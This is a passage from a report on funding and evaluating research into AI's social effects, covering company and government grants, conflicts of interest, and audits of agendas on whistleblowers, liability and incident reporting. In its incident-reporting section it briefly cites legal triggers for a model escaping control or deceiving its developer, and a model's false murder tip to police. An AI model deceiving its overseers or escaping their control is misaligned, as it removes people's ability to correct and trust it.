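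4. **A share in the gains.** Trials could give people capital accounts or dividends from AI, and researchers could compare ways to tax it.
5. **Public investment.** Pilot projects could create jobs in schools, libraries or health services, or guarantee work for people who have been unemployed for a long time.

Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million. At those sizes, the fund would pay for about seven to 40 projects. At recent exchange rates, a $5 million grant is worth about as much as the entire first phase of Britain's systemic grants.

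Large grants make some new kinds of evidence possible. One suggestion is a "fire drill" for retraining, in which organisers would rapidly expand a few promising programmes across a whole American state. This could show whether a programme that works for 300 carefully chosen people still works when it has to recruit hundreds of teachers in a month, which a small trial could not test.

Anthropic's funding rules exclude many people. It won't directly fund anything below $1 million, and individuals can't apply in their own name. It accepts applications from universities, research institutes, and non-profit organisations that have already run large-scale field experiments. A doctoral student, a local advice centre or a group of rejected job applicants would need to join a larger organisation's bid. Most trade unions would too, although several of the projects Anthropic wants to fund are about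 workers' influence.

Anthropic says it made the change because it had found it hard to manage many smaller grants at once under an earlier programme. It is open to partners who could run a set of small pilot projects, which would help if those partners looked for applicants outside the usual universities. But new researchers use small grants to build the record that a $5 million application requires, so somebody else will have to keep offering them.

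The priorities also reflect who funds the research. Nearly all of them concern how society should adapt to AI, with much less on whether companies should sell it more slowly or design it differently. The first priority and the tax research are partial exceptions, the latter because it covers taxes that Anthropic would have to pay, on computing power and on the tokens AI companies sell.

### Other companies and foundations

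OpenAI and Google have run smaller programmes for outsiders. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. The same year Google announced a $20 million fund for think tanks and universities that study AI's effects on society. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also support the Alignment Project, but its research is mostly technical.

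Humanity AI is the largest recent commitment by foundations to AI and society. Ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced it in October 2025 and plan to spend $500 million over five years on subjects such as democracy, education, work and culture. Only some of this will pay for research. Other philanthropic money goes to technical work. Schmidt Sciences' alignment agenda, for example, covers forecasting, measuring and correcting misaligned behaviour, and overseeing systems more capable than their overseers.

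Foundations can fund research on questions that neither companies nor ministers want answered. But much of their money originally came from technology companies, they seldom control any data, and a donor's fortune can vanish, as happened with the Future Fund in 2022.

| | British government | Anthropic | Foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for outside social research | £4 million in the first phase of systemic grants, plus later funds | $200 million for economic research | Part of Humanity AI's $500 million |
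| Data under its control | Tax and business records | Records of how people use Claude, and unreleased models | Very little |
| Likely sources of pressure | Ministers, elections, the wish to attract AI companies | Sales, competitors, lawsuits | Donors and trustees |

### What only a company can see

The best argument for hosting this research at AI companies is access. Sharma and colleagues could examine 1.5 million Claude conversations because some of them worked at Anthropic. A company also sees a new model months before the public does, so its researchers can start measuring before millions of people change their habits. Anthropic has promised to publish more detailed and more frequent figures on how people use AI at work, and to report how much AI has sped up its own research.

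Still, a company's data cover only its own product. Usage records may show that an accountant asked Claude to check a spreadsheet, but not whether the accounting firm later hired fewer trainees. Government records could help show this, and the AI Economics Institute hopes to link company data with tax records and the national business register. Its chairman, the economist Simon Johnson, said AI companies had not refused any of its requests so far, according to Head Topics' *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records*.

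That is encouraging, but the arrangement is new and depends on goodwill. The usage figures that AI companies publish usually leave out business accounts, where the largest effects on employment may be. Under the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), firms have promised to share data on how they adopt AI, but only in aggregate, and an average for a whole firm can't show whether its youngest workers lost out. The more important test will be whether companies cooperate when the AI Economics Institute asks for data that could embarrass them or support a new tax.

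### Does the money bend the results?

The best evidence on company funding comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed studies comparing company-funded research on drugs and medical devices with other research. The company-funded studies were about 27% more likely to report that a product worked. Standard checks for poor methods could not explain the difference. A company can get a favorable result from a well-run trial, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak alternative.

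Funding may affect research on AI and society differently, because a study of retraining, for example, doesn't test a product the funder sells. There is less direct evidence in this field. Strauss and colleagues found only a small gap between companies and universities in the share of papers on high-risk uses and problems. Anthropic has also published unflattering results, including the finding that users often approved of conversations that could distort their beliefs. But outsiders can count only what a company publishes, so they can't tell from either fact how much it holds back.

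Government hosts also have conflicts of interest. When the systemic grants opened, the science minister, Peter Kyle, presented them as a way to build public trust and so speed up the country's adoption of AI. ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* reports that the government signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic when it renamed AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in credits for a new state biosecurity laboratory. AISI also works closely with the companies whose models it tests. Officials may hesitate to offend a company whose help they need, though none of this shows that anyone has softened a finding.

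The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* states that the agreement gives Google DeepMind no advantage in competing for government contracts. A similar clause for research could state that the company has no say over which findings the government publishes.

### Safeguards and their limits

Suppose the firm that sells the CV-screening model offers to pay for a study of whether it rejects good applicants. A researcher could accept the money on these conditions:

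- The researcher draws the sample of rejected CVs from the full records. Otherwise the firm could supply the easy cases.
- The researcher preregisters the study, which means publishing the questions, measures and planned analysis before seeing the data. Readers can then notice if an awkward result goes missing.
- The firm may check the paper for trade secrets and personal data within a fixed period, such as 30 days, but it can't block publication or change the conclusions.
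- The firm pays in full even if the early results are bad.
- Another team can repeat the analysis on the same records under secure conditions.

Meta's research on the 2020 US election shows the limits of such safeguards. Outside academics took no money from the company, preregistered their studies and had the final say over the papers, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, concluded in *Independence by permission* (2023) that the research was trustworthy but the arrangement was not a model for others. The academics depended on Meta to tell them what data existed, and Meta could decide whether to allow another study.

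Preregistration and publication rights protect a study once somebody has agreed to do it, but they don't help with questions that nobody funds. The CV-screening firm could fund ten honest studies of how much time its product saves and none of what happens to rejected applicants, and all ten would meet the conditions above.

One remedy is to separate funding from the choice of projects. Several companies could pay into a fund and let an outside panel, with members from unions and consumer groups, select the studies. The systemic grants partly did this with their 150 reviewers and expert panel, but AISI made the final decisions. Another remedy is a law that gives qualified researchers access to company records without the companies' permission. Companies would reasonably worry about users' privacy, but secure facilities already let researchers work with tax and health records without taking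 copies away.

A small study of rejected job applicants does not currently suit any of the main funders. It is too small for Anthropic's fund and hard to present as a matter of national security, and the firm with the records has little reason to help. A foundation could pay a university and an advice centre to recruit the applicants directly. The researchers would learn less about how the model scored each CV, but would not need the vendor's permission to publish.

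## Checking whether an agenda changed anything

In 2009 William Sutherland and other conservation scientists published 100 priority questions about protecting the world's biodiversity. Nearly a decade later, *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, by Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, was the first published attempt to check how much progress researchers had made on them. The work took 45 authors, who surveyed 222 scientists and practitioners and used the titles and abstracts of 6,934 review papers.

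The amount of work involved is one reason authors seldom check the effects of their own agendas. Funding also tends to run out once an agenda is published, and its authors move on to other jobs. Few people want to report that their agenda was ignored. Some questions are also too broad for anyone to tell whether they have been answered.

### What can happen to a question

Suppose an agenda asked in 2024 whether recruiters still read the CVs that a screening model scores badly. A few years later, any of these may be true:

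- **Somebody studied it.** Researchers watched recruiters at two firms, but the firms were too unusual to say much about others.
- **Somebody answered it.** A larger study found that recruiters at most big employers open fewer than one in 20 of the low-scoring CVs.
- **Somebody used the answer.** Because of that study, a regulator made employers have a person read a sample of them.
- **Events overtook it.** Employers replaced the recruiters with AI agents, so there is nobody left to watch.

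These outcomes need not come in order. A legislature could require employers to read a sample even if no one had done a study. The people who wrote the agenda might welcome the law, but they couldn't call it a success for research.

### What older lists achieved

Citations are the easiest evidence to collect. By July 2016, other publications had cited the 2009 biodiversity list 229 times, and 70 of them did so to justify research on one of its topics. Those 70 are better evidence than the total, but they don't show that the list caused the research. An ecologist already planning to study rivers would have good reason to cite a list that includes rivers as a priority.

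Jucker and colleagues also asked which questions researchers had neglected. Survey respondents scored the questions for relevance, and the team estimated research effort by counting review papers since 2009. Relevance and effort were only weakly correlated (0.29). Twenty-one questions had above-average relevance but below-average effort. Many of these were about freshwater, the effects of conservation projects, or how society shapes people's relationship with nature.

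Even the weak correlation is hard to interpret. People gave higher scores to topics they knew well, so a heavily studied topic may have seemed relevant because it was familiar. Researchers may also have worked on the most pressing problems without using the list.

A stronger test would compare questions that narrowly made a list with those that narrowly missed it. Sutherland's later exercise on science and policy would suit this, because its organisers also published the rejected questions. If the list had an effect, research on the included questions should have outpaced research on the rejected ones only after publication. The comparison would be rough, since the workshop rewrote most of the questions, but it would give some idea of what would have happened without the list.

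Sutherland and colleagues describe their earlier exercises as "remarkably influential". They report that two of the resulting papers were the most downloaded ever in their journals, and that the UK Marine Science Strategy cited one paper as the basis for its priority research questions. Downloads show only that people were curious. The marine strategy is much better evidence, because it means a government adopted questions from the list. But the group is reporting on its own work, and it doesn't say whether the strategy led anyone to fund or do different research, which matters most. One of the 40 questions on science and policy is what impact research on that subject has had.

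### Whistleblowers

The sociotechnical agenda by Curtis and colleagues is only two years old, so it is early to expect answers. But governments and courts have since taken up the subjects of at least three of its 15 proposals: whistleblowers, liability and accidents.

Curtis and colleagues wanted to know what keeps potential whistleblowers at AI companies from reporting dangers, and which kinds of help would make the most difference. These employees have often signed non-disclosure agreements, and what worries them may not be illegal, because few laws cover advanced AI. The proposal is to protect a wider range of disclosures, set up a legal defence fund, and provide security advice and contacts with regulators and journalists.

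Parts of the proposal are now in place. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of developers of the most advanced models whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from such a risk, even if the company has broken no law. This protection does not extend to reports of algorithmic bias, which the proposal also mentions. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A non-profit, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, helps insiders ask outside experts questions anonymously.

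Research probably had some influence on the Californian law. An expert report for the governor recommended whistleblower protections in June 2025, and the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said the bill drew on it. But Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, had already included such protections in 2024, so they might well have become law without the report. Nothing in this history suggests that the agenda by Curtis and colleagues influenced the law.

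The laws also don't answer the original question of which kind of help works best. SB 53 should provide some evidence, since California's attorney general has to publish summary information about employees' reports every year from 2027. But a low number of reports could mean either that companies are careful or that their employees are afraid. Researchers could learn more by describing the same danger to many AI employees, varying the support offered, and asking each whether they would report it.

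### Liability

The proposal on liability calls for effective rules on who is legally responsible for harm from AI. One of its ideas is to clarify what an injured person must prove about the cause of the harm. Much research on liability already existed, as the proposal acknowledges, so any influence of the agenda is even harder to detect.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have done much of this. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. A study for the European Parliament's research service recommended widening the proposal in September 2024. Although legislators had this research, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

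The EU did revise its general rules on defective products, which now treat software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put them into national law. An injured person will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the rules cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, so a job applicant unfairly rejected by a CV-screening model would need to use discrimination law instead.

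Derek Mobley, an American job applicant, is trying this in a discrimination lawsuit against Workday, a company whose software many employers use to screen applications. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent and could therefore be liable itself. In May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether any discrimination took place.

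A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could pursue product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, which left the main legal questions undecided. California has also passed AB 316, which bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

The two judges were mostly applying old legal ideas, such as "agent" and "product", to new facts. Legal scholarship may have helped the lawyers, but the rulings are poor evidence that a research agenda shaped the law. They also don't show whether companies now build safer products, which an "effective" liability rule would have to achieve. Researchers could study this by comparing how vendors test screening software before and after a ruling like the one against Workday, or by asking insurers whether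 they have changed their prices.

### Accidents

Curtis and colleagues wanted templates for the AI Incident Database, and they wanted the US standards agency NIST to add guidance on analysing whole systems to its risk management framework. They also warned that investigators could not reconstruct an accident unless somebody had set up monitoring beforehand.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counts over 10,000 AI safety incidents in the news since 2014. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), the AI Incident Database contained hundreds of failures by 2025, which editors had collected by hand from the media. Critics object that news stories reveal little about how an organisation introduced a system and what went wrong along the way. For example, a journalist may learn that a hospital's software failed without learning that staff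 had complained about it for months.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the database offers several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to all of its incidents. The schemes the paper describes sort incidents mainly by cause or type of harm. That is useful for counting incidents but falls well short of the analysis of organisations that Curtis and colleagues had in mind.

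Other researchers have worked on methods for reporting and investigating incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, on matters such as near misses and what should happen after a report. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) set out which activity logs and other records an investigator needs. They trace an incident through a chain of causes that includes the agent's training, its inputs and its errors. Their approach is closer to the chain-of-events thinking that Dobbe criticises than to Leveson's STAMP. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that AI incident analysis is still at an early stage.

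Legislators have gone further with duties to report.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after a model escapes control or someone steals or alters its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer and so materially raises catastrophic risk |
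| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition. Most of the EU's duties for high-risk systems have not started yet, so people will not learn much from European reports for some time.

Neither definition would clearly have covered the false murder tip in Philadelphia, which did no serious harm. Even when an incident counts, companies usually have 15 days to report it, longer than the nine days Anthropic took to tell the police. Aviation and other mature industries systematically collect reports of near misses like the false tip. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

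Automated monitoring won't fill the gap by itself. In one study of generative AI cloud services, people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of the incidents. So companies also need a way for users and bystanders to report problems.

Research may have shaped these duties. According to the AI Incident Database, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, built its common reporting framework on foundations the database "helped lay", and that framework led to work on formal standards at the standards bodies ETSI and ISO. This is plausible, but it is the database's own account. This process also began years before 2024, so the agenda by Curtis and colleagues can't have prompted it. Nor can the agenda explain the EU's reporting duty, which was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

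The agenda's strongest link to later work may be through its first author, Samuel Curtis, who was at The Future Society, a non-profit, when the agenda was published. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) argues that monitoring incidents can provide the evidence for setting and enforcing "red lines", the limits that AI should never cross. The report shows the organisation's continued interest in the subject, but it might have taken up the subject without the agenda.

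The biggest gap is still the lack of independent investigation. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an agency to investigate significant AI incidents and recommend safety improvements. Transport already has such bodies. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the fatal Uber crash, but the public account of why the model sent the false tip comes from Anthropic. It is unclear whether any independent body has published a comparable investigation of a general-purpose model.

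### What the UK grants have produced

When the AI Security Institute announced its 20 systemic safety projects, it promised "crucial insights" within 12 months. The announcement lists the project leads and titles, so anyone looking for the results has to search for each project by name.

One easily found result is *Adding Fuel to Fire*, published in February 2026 by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The institute's security research centre had been studying AI-enabled disinformation after attacks and other crises. In *Meta Oversight Board*, a public comment to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, Stockwell (2025) confirms that the project was part of the grants programme.

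*UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) describes how researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed 25 experts and simulated a security incident. They identified at least 15 international crises since July 2024 in which AI-enabled disinformation played a role, including the aftermath of the Southport murders. The tactics included deepfakes, networks of bots, and false material meant to corrupt the data that AI models learn from.

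The researchers recommended that:

- the government set thresholds for when such disinformation requires a response, and agree on how to share data with AI companies
- AI companies show prominent warnings when people ask chatbots about a crisis that is still unfolding
- the communications regulator, Ofcom, examine how people make money from this disinformation, as part of a planned consultation on fraudulent advertising

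The project answered part of its question. It found AI-enabled disinformation in 15 crises, but this does not show how much disorder the disinformation caused, since rumours spread after attacks long before chatbots existed. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* brought the report to a wider audience, but press coverage does not show that anyone used the report. The recommendation to Ofcom is the easiest to check, because a reader can see whether the consultation covered the subject and cited the report.

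Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham received a grant to develop ways of investigating and learning from AI incidents, which bears directly on the accident proposal. But Macrae had already argued in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* that AI governance should learn from air crash investigators, so the idea did not start with the grant or with the agenda by Curtis and colleagues. The grant may still have paid for work that Macrae could not otherwise have funded.

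Projects without an easily found report may still have succeeded. Academic papers can take a year or more to appear after a project ends, and some results may have gone privately to officials. The AI Security Institute could clear this up with one page listing each project's publications and who has used them.

### A test for new agendas

Before relying on a new agenda, a reader can check each important question for three things:

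- **A named owner.** A person or organisation has agreed to follow the question, even if others do the research.
- **An answer that would count.** The agenda describes a finding that would settle the question, or at least change what somebody does.
- **A date for review.** The owner will report publicly on that date, even if nothing has happened.

None of the three proposals audited here has any of these, although Curtis and colleagues included only ideas that somebody was available to discuss. The whistleblower proposal could pass with a few more sentences. For example, a named legal charity might agree to find out which of a defence fund, an anonymous adviser or a direct line to a regulator does most to make employees of AI companies willing to report a danger. The answer would count if one kind of support raised the share who would report by at least ten percentage points more than the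 others did, or if a study large enough to detect such a difference found none. In June 2028, the charity would report whether anyone had studied the question, answered it or used the answer, or whether new laws had made it obsolete.
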